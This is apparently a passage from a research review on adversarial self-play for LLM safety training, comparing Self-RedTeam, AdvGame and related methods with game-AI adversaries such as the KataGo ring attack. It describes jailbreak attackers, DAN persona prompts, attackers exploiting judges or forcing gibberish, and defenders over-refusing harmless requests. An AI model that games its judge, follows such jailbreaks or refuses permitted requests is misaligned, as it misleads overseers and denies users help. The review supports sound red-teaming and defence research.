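The theorem can still be used to test a defender. If an equilibrium defender is safe on every prompt, then one prompt that reliably gets a harmful answer shows that a defender isn't at an equilibrium. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. But 37% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests still worked against the largest model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, down from 74% before training. The defender was still far from an equilibrium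 and had become safe mainly against the attacker it trained with.

Self-play could still be worthwhile if it beats ordinary safety training. Liu and colleagues compared it with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. In both cases, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary chat as well to preserve its general abilities. Each cell below gives the ASR, here the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, first for the defender trained on fixed attacks and then for the one trained through self-play. HarmBench contains attacks from many existing methods, and DAN contains prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

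| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 32.8% → 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 21.4% → 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 8.4% → 6.4% | 10.4% → 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 13.7% → 14.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% → 24.0% | 26.0% → 22.1% | 45.2% → 39.6% |

Self-play does better in every comparison on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On the other two benchmarks it makes little difference, except for the Llama model that began without refusals. Self-play also added 50% more training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an opponent that adapts.

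Self-play's lead is larger without the chat fine-tuning. The 14B model trained against fixed attacks then has an ASR of 51% on WildJailbreak and 12% on DAN, compared with 27% and 4% for the one trained with self-play. But both models lost much of their ability to follow ordinary instructions. Their win rates against GPT-4o on a standard test fell from 37% to between 21% and 23%.

### Two roles in one set of weights

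La Malfa and colleagues also object to the shared weights. Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes attack x, and π(y|x) the probability that it answers x with y. Each role learns only from the text it wrote itself, which gives two update directions:

attacker: a = −E[ r ∇log π(x) ]

defender: d = E[ r ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so a makes that attack more likely and d makes the unsafe answer less likely. When the defender earns a positive reward, a makes the attack less likely and d makes the safe answer more likely. The shared weights move along a + d. Each role learns only from its own text. If both instead followed the full gradient of the average reward, their updates would cancel exactly, because each objective is the negative of the other.

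If the roles had separate weights, a small step of size η would raise the defender's reward against the current attacks by about η‖d‖². With shared weights the attacker's update moves the defender too, and the improvement is about

η( ‖d‖² + a·d )

The attacker's improvement against the current defender is η(‖a‖² + a·d), where a·d measures how far the two roles' update directions agree. If a·d is positive, practice at attacking also helps the defence, and both roles learn faster than they would apart, but if it is negative, each role undoes part of what the other learns.

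La Malfa and colleagues argue that the updates conflict and leave the model strong in neither role. They call this self-consistency, meaning that the model stops writing attacks it can already resist but doesn't discover stronger ones. But the algebra doesn't determine the sign of a·d, and they don't measure it. An attacker with its own weights would also stop writing attacks that fail, so this behaviour alone isn't evidence that the updates conflict.

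Liu and colleagues share the weights because this needs far less memory than two models and lets a model find its own blind spots. But in training runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks, and they suggest that the model's safety training can leak into the attacker through the shared weights. With the Qwen models, the attacker refused only about 0.1% or less, so the problem depends heavily on the starting model.

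To separate the roles, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the model and train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Because each role updates different weights, neither can undo the other's updates. For the 14B model, the adapters add about 2% to the number of parameters.

They tested attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In cross-play, each method's attacker faces the other method's defender.

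| Attacker | Target | ASR at 3B | ASR at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Defender with separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The attacks on the untrained model are better evidence about the attackers than cross-play is, because every attacker faces the same target. In cross-play the target changes along with the attacker, so a weak Self-RedTeam defender could explain part of the difference.

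Besides sharing one model between both roles, Self-RedTeam retrains every weight, which may damage small models. At 3B it cut average accuracy on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter model scored 73.8%. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker also often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. Testing a single adapter shared by both roles would have separated the effect of sharing from that of full retraining, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a test.

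The defender results depend on model size. At 3B, separate adapters were clearly safer than Self-RedTeam, with an ASR of 72% against 89% on WildJailbreak and 9% against 16% on HarmBench. At 14B, Self-RedTeam was safer on both, with 66% against 71% on WildJailbreak and 6% against 9% on HarmBench. Separate adapters also introduced instability. One 7B run collapsed and afterwards complied with only 3% of harmless requests. The experiments therefore make a good case for separate adapters in small models, but not for the general claim that shared weights severely impair the game.

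### Two models with opposed rewards

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses separate models for the attacker and defender. GPT-4.1 scores how far each answer fulfils the harmful goal, and the two models receive opposing rewards based on that score. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests that bypass the attacker. The defender is rewarded for answering these helpfully, so it would lose half of its possible reward if it refused everything.

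When both models start untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, so the attacker gets a 200-step head start. The two models then take turns training, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps. With three runs per version, skipping the head start raised the average ASR against the defender on WildJailbreak from 22% to 32%, although the runs varied widely. A larger attacker also seemed to help the defender. The ASR against a 7B defender was 32% after co-training with a 7B attacker and 21% with a 14B one, in one run each. Both results suggest that training against a stronger attacker makes the defender more robust.

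The improvement was smaller on DAN, where ASR fell from 39% to 24% with the 14B attacker. The paper suggests this may be because the attacker used a narrow range of attacks. It also recommends stopping when the attack reward levels off, since further training risks overfitting the defender to those attacks. The defender still failed against about a quarter of these old jailbreaks, so a level reward may not mean the game has reached an equilibrium.

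This defender looks much safer than Self-RedTeam's, with 5% against 17% on HarmBench, but such comparisons need caution because reported results for Self-RedTeam vary widely. For Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B, the paper lists an ASR of 41% on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report 49%, and La Malfa and colleagues measured 73%. The three figures for the untrained model are all between 86% and 90%, so the spread probably comes from differences in how each group trained or prompted Self-RedTeam.

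### Are the attacks more varied?

The two co-training papers' results on attack variety seem to conflict, but the details of the experiments explain most of the difference. In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced attacks 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a frozen defender. The 2025 version reported 21.8%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its attacker collapsed onto a few framings, mostly requests for help with a thriller or crime novel.

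| | Liu and colleagues | *Learning to Attack and Defend* |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers compared | One co-trained, one with a frozen defender | Three with a frozen defender |
| Training before the test | About 200 steps | 200 steps |
| Distance measured between | Attacks on different requests | Eight attacks on the same request |
| Main finding | The co-trained attacker is more varied | All three are narrow |

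The collapse measured in *Learning to Attack and Defend* occurred in attackers that faced a fixed GPT-4.1, and the paper doesn't compare them with a co-trained attacker. Liu and colleagues' attacker also collapsed against a frozen defender, so the two papers' results agree for fixed defenders. Self-RedTeam's attacker is untrained when co-training starts and only has to keep its variety, while the attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* first trains alone for 200 steps and would have to regain its variety.

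Most of self-play's 17.8% gain in diversity over the frozen-defender attacker reflects variety that the frozen-defender attacker lost in training. Compared with the untrained attacker, self-play raised diversity by only 4%, from 0.832 to 0.866. Some of the lost variety may be in topics, because the measure compares attacks on different requests. Only about 60% of the frozen-defender attacker's rewrites were faithful, and it kept returning to disinformation campaigns regardless of the seed.

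A count of strategies gives stronger support to self-play. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks per attacker to one of 35 known tactics. They then computed an effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the tactics' shares p. This equals the number of tactics used when all are equally common. It was 1.9 for the attacker trained against a frozen defender, and 86% of that attacker's attacks wrapped the request in a detailed story. It was 4.6 for the self-play attacker, which used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. They give no count for the untrained attacker, so it isn't clear whether self-play added strategies or kept those already there.

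The paper also cites perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, as evidence that the attacks are new. Self-play attacks have a perplexity of 24.7 under the untrained model, compared with a baseline of 8.6. The main text attributes the baseline to the attacker trained against a frozen defender, but the appendix attributes it to the untrained attacker. If the appendix is right, a gap is almost inevitable, because a model assigns high probability to its own writing. In either case, odd wording would raise perplexity as readily as a new strategy.

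Another result from Liu and colleagues is evidence against the game being the cause of more diverse attacks. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, below even the attacker trained against a frozen defender. Training against a defender that kept learning therefore wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied. Private reasoning may matter more than Liu and colleagues allow when they credit co-evolution. Separating the weights doesn't clearly increase diversity either. La Malfa and colleagues' attackers repeated less wording than Self-RedTeam's, but their attacks were about as similar in meaning.

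Co-training may therefore delay narrowing without preventing it. That would fit Tava's experiment, where the co-trained attacker stayed varied for longer but ended almost as narrow as the one trained against a frozen defender.

Reaching an equilibrium wouldn't guarantee variety either. In the game of role-play and encoding, the attacker had to mix its attacks because the defender could guard against only one at a time, but a language model can learn to resist both. Once the model is safe on every prompt, all harmful prompts for which refusal is the only safe response earn the attacker zero reward, so an attacker that repeats one of them forever is still at an equilibrium. To encourage variety, Tan and colleagues reduce their attacker's reward for attacks that resemble its earlier successes, even though it faces a defender that keeps learning.

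## What have trained adversaries done in board games, simulated worlds and image recognition?

Self-play is easier to test in competitive games than in language, because the rules determine who won. Researchers freeze a player that has finished training, the victim, and train a new opponent, the adversary, only to beat it. If the adversary's average payoff exceeds the value of the game, self-play did not reach an equilibrium. The excess is also a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much the strongest possible opponent against it could gain.

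### Winning without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots. The victims had already trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could play against the victim but had no access to the victim's weights.

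In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner and fed it a fixed, typical starting position instead. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. Blinding made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, and it lost 78% of those games. Odd behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

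The trick worked less well where the rules limited it. In sumo wrestling a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The original game counted a fall before any contact as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues changed this rule so that attacks without contact could win.

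The researchers also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the repaired runner, then won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it. A runner that trained only against the adversary also lost the ability to play ordinary opponents.

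### A hidden weakness in Go programs

The robots weren't especially good athletes, so they might have failed from lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any person. KataGo uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends largely on how much it searches per move, measured in "visits".

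A new adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn very little. So Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo earned no points for territory with enemy stones in it. A human player might well have passed in the same position and considered the game won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and that they had set it to use.

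The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another, which found a deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

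This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo but not to play Go well.

People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed people could beat the strongest Go programs by "playing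 dumb", even after giving them nine stones.

The adversary had therefore found a general weakness that a person could understand and exploit, and no one seems to have exploited it in the three years KataGo had been public. But the adversary found the ring attack only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick, just as the attacker in the earlier toy example would switch attacks only after the defender was repaired.

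### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, after which it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and retraining the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

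| Defence | New adversary's method | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring attack, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring attack, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
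| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from taking one back. The other attacks in the table are all variations on the ring, with differences in details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to people and don't make the attack harder for them to stop, but KataGo's defence against one variation often failed against the next.

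The nine rounds are the closest parallel to co-training a language model. The final victim beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it was still easy to train a new adversary that could break it, using less than 5% of the victim's training compute. Every adversary in the nine rounds used some form of ring attack, so the long contest had explored only one family of weaknesses. Some earlier victims looked robust, but Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries trained against them had just got stuck during training, since the last adversary beat all of those victims.

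The repairs did make attacks require more computing. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is the computing needed to find them, since the attack side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defence.

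Ordinary self-play is a suspected cause of the weakness, because a player that only meets its equal has little incentive to explore unusual positions. One remedy is to train against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a fighting game and reports that such methods made players harder to exploit than single-player training did, but that a trained adversary eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. Playing strength is also a poor guide to robustness. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a gap of 28 points between closely matched players when each faced an adversary trained to beat it, though it used only one training run per player.

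### Impossible levels and regret

In Go, one player's loss is the other's win, so it makes sense to reward an adversary for the victim's loss. In games that aren't zero-sum, the adversary can earn that reward by sabotaging the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which every victim scored zero against such an adversary because the adversary didn't collect coins, so the scores weren't evidence of the victims' weaknesses.

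Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied the same problem in mazes. In unsupervised environment design, one model, the designer, is trained to build levels on which another model, the agent, can learn. The designer places the agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid. In minimax training, the designer's reward is the negative of the agent's score, so it learns to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing.

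Their solution is to reward the designer for the agent's regret:

regret = best achievable score on the level − score the agent achieved

The table shows three made-up levels.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Minimax designer's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

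The minimax designer picks the level with the walled-off goal, because no agent can score above 0 there. The regret designer picks the winding maze, which is hard for this agent but solvable. Once the agent has learned to score 0.75 in the maze, its regret there falls to 0.05, and the designer does better by building a different level.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in practice, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. Regret is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average. This estimate can be too low or too high. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for building it. Two equally good agents whose scores vary between attempts will show some regret, because the formula compares a best score with an average.

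PAIRED still worked much better than the alternatives on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after training on random levels. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the others never reached it.

A better choice of payoff got rid of the impossible levels, and a game with regret as its payoff can still be zero-sum. Dennis and colleagues' proof treats the designer and the antagonist as one player, which gains exactly the regret that the agent tries to reduce. In the experiments, though, agents learned to solve more complex mazes when they trained on their own scores than on regret, which is a noisy signal.

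The choice of payoff also affects which agent looks best. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels, where one policy scores 0 on both and the other scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The first policy has the better worst score, but its worst regret is 100, compared with 1 for the second. They prove that minimising the worst regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, as long as such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is large compared with the variation in scores among successes and among failures.

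### Image classifiers and the wrong loss

Attacks on image classifiers change pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier name the wrong object. In standard adversarial training, the attacker and defender play a zero-sum game over cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is a substitute for the real objective, which is whether the label is wrong, because a yes-or-no outcome gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow.

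Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that using cross-entropy in place of classification error works for the defender but not for the attacker. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering it therefore limits the error, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing an error.

Their example is easy to check with ten classes. Suppose the classifier gives one altered image a probability of 0.11 for the correct label, 0.09 for one wrong label and 0.10 for each of the rest. The correct label still has the highest probability, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. Another altered image gets 0.49 for the correct label and 0.51 for a wrong one. The classifier now gets the label wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects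 the first image, which is a failed attack.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different quantity to maximise, the margin:

margin = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. For the probabilities above, it is −0.01 for the first image and +0.02 for the second, so the attacker now picks the second, which the classifier gets wrong. The attacker searches separately for the best change towards each wrong label and keeps the most successful one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. Because the two sides now optimise different quantities, their training game is non-zero-sum, although the attacker is still trained to cause errors and the defender to avoid them.

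The main benefit was that accuracy stayed stable late in training. In standard adversarial training, a classifier's accuracy on attacked images often peaks and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, standard training's accuracy under a common attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last. With the margin attacker, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The difference was smaller under a stronger attack, where accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.6% with standard training and from 44.3% to 44.1% with the margin attacker. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so a developer who stops standard training at the right moment loses little by not using the margin attacker.

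The margin objective is also useful for testing how robust classifiers are. On nine of the most robust classifiers available, the new attack's accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a much more complex combination of four attacks. But an existing attack that also targets particular wrong labels did just as well with the same number of steps, so the advantage isn't unique to the new formulation.

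### What carries over to language models

The technical reason for Robey and colleagues' change mostly doesn't apply here, because reinforcement learning can use a yes-or-no verdict directly. The underlying mistake is still possible when the judge gives a graded score. Suppose an answer counts as a failure if it scores above 0.5. One attack always produces answers that score 0.45, while another produces answers that score 0.9 four times in ten and 0 otherwise. An attacker that maximises the average score will choose the first attack, which averages 0.45 against 0.36, even though it never succeeds.

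A bigger difference is that language has no agreed win condition. The dispute over KataGo's passing concerned a single scoring rule, which anyone can look up, but there is no such rule for how much detail makes an answer harmful. The judge decides instead, so an attacker can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, as Tava's attackers may have done.

*GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play, points out that a board-game player can't look robust by being passive, because every game ends. A language model can still look robust by refusing, which an attacker rewarded for regret would in principle expose. In the earlier game with one harmful and one harmless prompt, the best achievable scores are 0 and 1, so a defender that refuses everything has a regret of 0 on the harmful prompt and 1 on the harmless one. The attacker would therefore send the harmless prompt. For real prompts, however, someone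 has to estimate the best achievable answer, and both the reference model and the judge can get it wrong.

Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside Go. Go programs are far better than people, their opponents have a limited set of legal moves, and a player can in principle become robust without giving anything up. Language models have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all. But they may not share KataGo's blind spots, because KataGo learned from games against itself and language models start from a vast range of human writing. The testing method is safer to apply to language models than the win rates are. KataGo's repaired versions looked secure against every adversary they had trained with, and their weakness became clear only when they were tested against a newly trained one.

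## What changes when attacker and defender have different goals?

In Go, whatever one player loses the other wins, but a language model can fail in ways that don't help an attacker. Paulus and colleagues based their training system, AdvGame, on this difference. They first described the system in December 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. AdvGame trains a separate attacker and defender together and gives the attacker its own goal instead of the negative of the defender's.

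The defender should comply if the request behind the attack is harmless and deflect if it is harmful. Deflecting means giving a readable answer that engages with the user and offers safe information on a related subject, but not the help requested. A flat refusal counts as a weak deflection.

### The gibberish argument

The simplest reward for the attacker would be the negative of the defender's reward, which would make the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. A defender that produces gibberish scores badly on any request, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The attacker can therefore win by making the defender produce gibberish, without getting any harmful help from it. Paulus and colleagues expect such training to miss the equilibrium and leave the defender vulnerable to real attacks.

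The deflection judge is instructed to score answers from 0 to 10, with 0 to 2 for answers that comply or are unreadable, 3 to 5 for flat refusals and 8 to 10 for excellent deflections. The scores below are made up but fit those bands, on the assumption that gibberish also gets 0 for compliance. In AdvGame, the attacker's reward on a harmful request is the compliance score.

| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's reward (deflection) | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame (compliance) |
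|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deflects safely | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, a gibberish answer from the defender earns the attacker as much as a complete jailbreak, and may be easier to cause. Suppose one attack garbles the answer 50% of the time, another gets harmful help 30% of the time, and the defender deflects both attacks the rest of the time. The garbling attack earns −4.5 on average and the jailbreak attack earns −6.3, so the attacker learns to garble answers. With AdvGame's rewards, the garbling attack averages 0.5 and the jailbreak attack 3.4.

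On a harmless request the two scores swap places. The defender now earns the compliance score and the attacker earns the deflection score.

| Answer to a harmless request | Defender's reward (compliance) | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame (deflection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the request is harmless, an attacker with negated rewards would do best by getting the defender to produce gibberish. AdvGame's attacker instead tries to make the request look harmful so that the defender withholds help. Its instructions are to provoke a refusal, although a polite evasion scores higher than a flat refusal under the judge's bands. With both harmful and harmless requests, the attacker succeeds when the defender mistakes one kind for the other.

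This game is closer to zero-sum than its name suggests. Any pair of rewards can be split into an opposed part (half their difference) and a shared part (half their sum). For the harmful request, the shared part is 4.5 if the defender complies, 5 if it deflects and 0 if it writes gibberish. The pattern is nearly the same for the harmless request. AdvGame therefore amounts to a contest over whether the defender complies, plus a penalty for both players if the defender writes gibberish.

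### Which player gains from gibberish depends on the judge

The argument depends on a judge that penalizes bad writing. Self-RedTeam's judge labels only whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If it labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, then under Liu and colleagues' rewards, a gibberish answer to a harmful prompt earns the attacker −h + f, less than the h + f it gets for a harmful answer. Gibberish labeled the same way on a harmless prompt earns the defender its full reward.

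AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, has the opposite weakness on harmful requests. Its attack score is high only if the defender's answer is on topic and also harmful or detailed. If the defender answers with gibberish, the attacker scores about 0, and the defender, which earns one minus that score, gets nearly the maximum. A separate rule counters one such trick by giving no reward to a defender that answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script.

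| Rewards on a harmful request | Gibberish earns the attacker | Gibberish earns the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection score, negated for the attacker | Its highest reward | Its lowest reward |
| Self-RedTeam | A middling reward | A middling reward |
| AdvGRPO | Its lowest reward | Its highest reward |
| AdvGame | Its lowest reward or close to it | Its lowest reward or close to it |

AdvGame has an advantage here because it scores the attacker and defender separately, and a gibberish reply from the defender scores badly for both. Rewarding the attacker for regret would not have the same effect. A better defender could have deflected the attack, so a gibberish reply produces as much regret as a jailbreak does.

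*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) keeps harmful conversations zero-sum but measures helpfulness separately. The attacker wins only if the whole conversation is harmful, so it gains nothing by making the defender produce gibberish. Refusing everything is optimal in this game too, so the paper looks for the defender that is most helpful in the worst case among those that never fail.

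Even with a negated deflection score, the exploit might not last. The defender also loses when it writes gibberish, so training discourages it from doing so, and the attacker could not exploit a defender that always deflected well. The objection therefore applies to what happens during training, not to the equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues don't report a run with negated rewards, so we don't know how often their attacker would have settled on this exploit.

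### One round of training

Like Self-RedTeam, AdvGame uses the plain requests in WildJailbreak as seeds. For each seed, training runs as follows.

1. The attacker is told whether the seed is harmful or harmless, and writes two disguised versions of it.
2. A judge checks whether each attack is faithful to the seed's intent. If only one is, it wins automatically. If neither is, the seed is skipped.
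3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful attack. It sees the attack but not the seed.
4. The judge compares the two answers to each attack and picks the better deflection for a harmful seed, or the more compliant answer for a harmless one.
5. The judge then compares the two attacks by looking at the winning answer to each. It now applies the attacker's standard, which favours compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on harmless ones.
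6. Each model trains to make its winning text more likely and its losing text less likely.

Step 5 makes the attacker's task harder because an attack has to succeed against the better of two answers. An attack that elicits harmful help half the time does so in both answers only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the judge sees a deflection. The same rule would make garbling harder, since both answers would have to be gibberish.

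The attacker and defender share no weights. Paulus and colleagues argue that any model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also prefer comparisons to separate scores because language models are more accurate at choosing the better of two answers than at scoring each one alone.

Both models learn through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains directly on such comparisons. For an answer y to an attack x, let

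g(y) = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the defender's current probability of giving that answer and π₀ its probability before training. If y₊ is the winning answer and y₋ the losing one, the defender's loss is

−log σ( β [ g(y₊) − g(y₋) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The attacker's loss has the same form, with the two attacks in place of the two answers:

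−log σ( β [ g(x₊) − g(x₋) ] )

Here g compares the attacker's current and original probabilities of writing each attack from the seed. Both losses start at 0.69 because g is initially zero for every text. If a model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, its loss falls to 0.63.

The formula comes from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(R(y)/β), where R is the reward, so the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in g. DPO assumes that the judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), so minimising the loss makes the judge's choices as likely as possible. DPO therefore needs no numerical reward, and the KL penalty is built in.

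Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the models can represent any distribution. Each attack has one best distribution of answers, and the attacker has one best response to a defender that uses those distributions. But the uniqueness comes from the KL penalty, so negated rewards would also give a unique equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety, because the defender's best distribution leaves some probability on every answer the original model might have given. It also assumes that the defender is given the seed, whereas the real defender has to infer the intent from the attack.

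Finally, AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's weights, samples training attacks and answers from the averaged models instead of the latest ones, and returns the averaged models at the end. The decay rate is 0.95, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new weights, although the paper's printed formula reverses these shares.

### Safer answers, at some cost to Llama

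Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama attacker started from a version with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks. The first four rows below give the share of harmful prompts that got an answer GPT-4o judged harmful, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better. WildGuardTest is another set of adversarial prompts, MMLU tests knowledge, IFBench tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult user requests. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Linux process.

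| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
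| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| Complies, WildJailbreak harmless | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Complies, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues describe the defender as more helpful and more resilient. This is fair for Qwen, apart from a small loss of compliance. Llama also became safer on all four tests and did better on Arena-Hard, but it stopped complying with nearly three in ten harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

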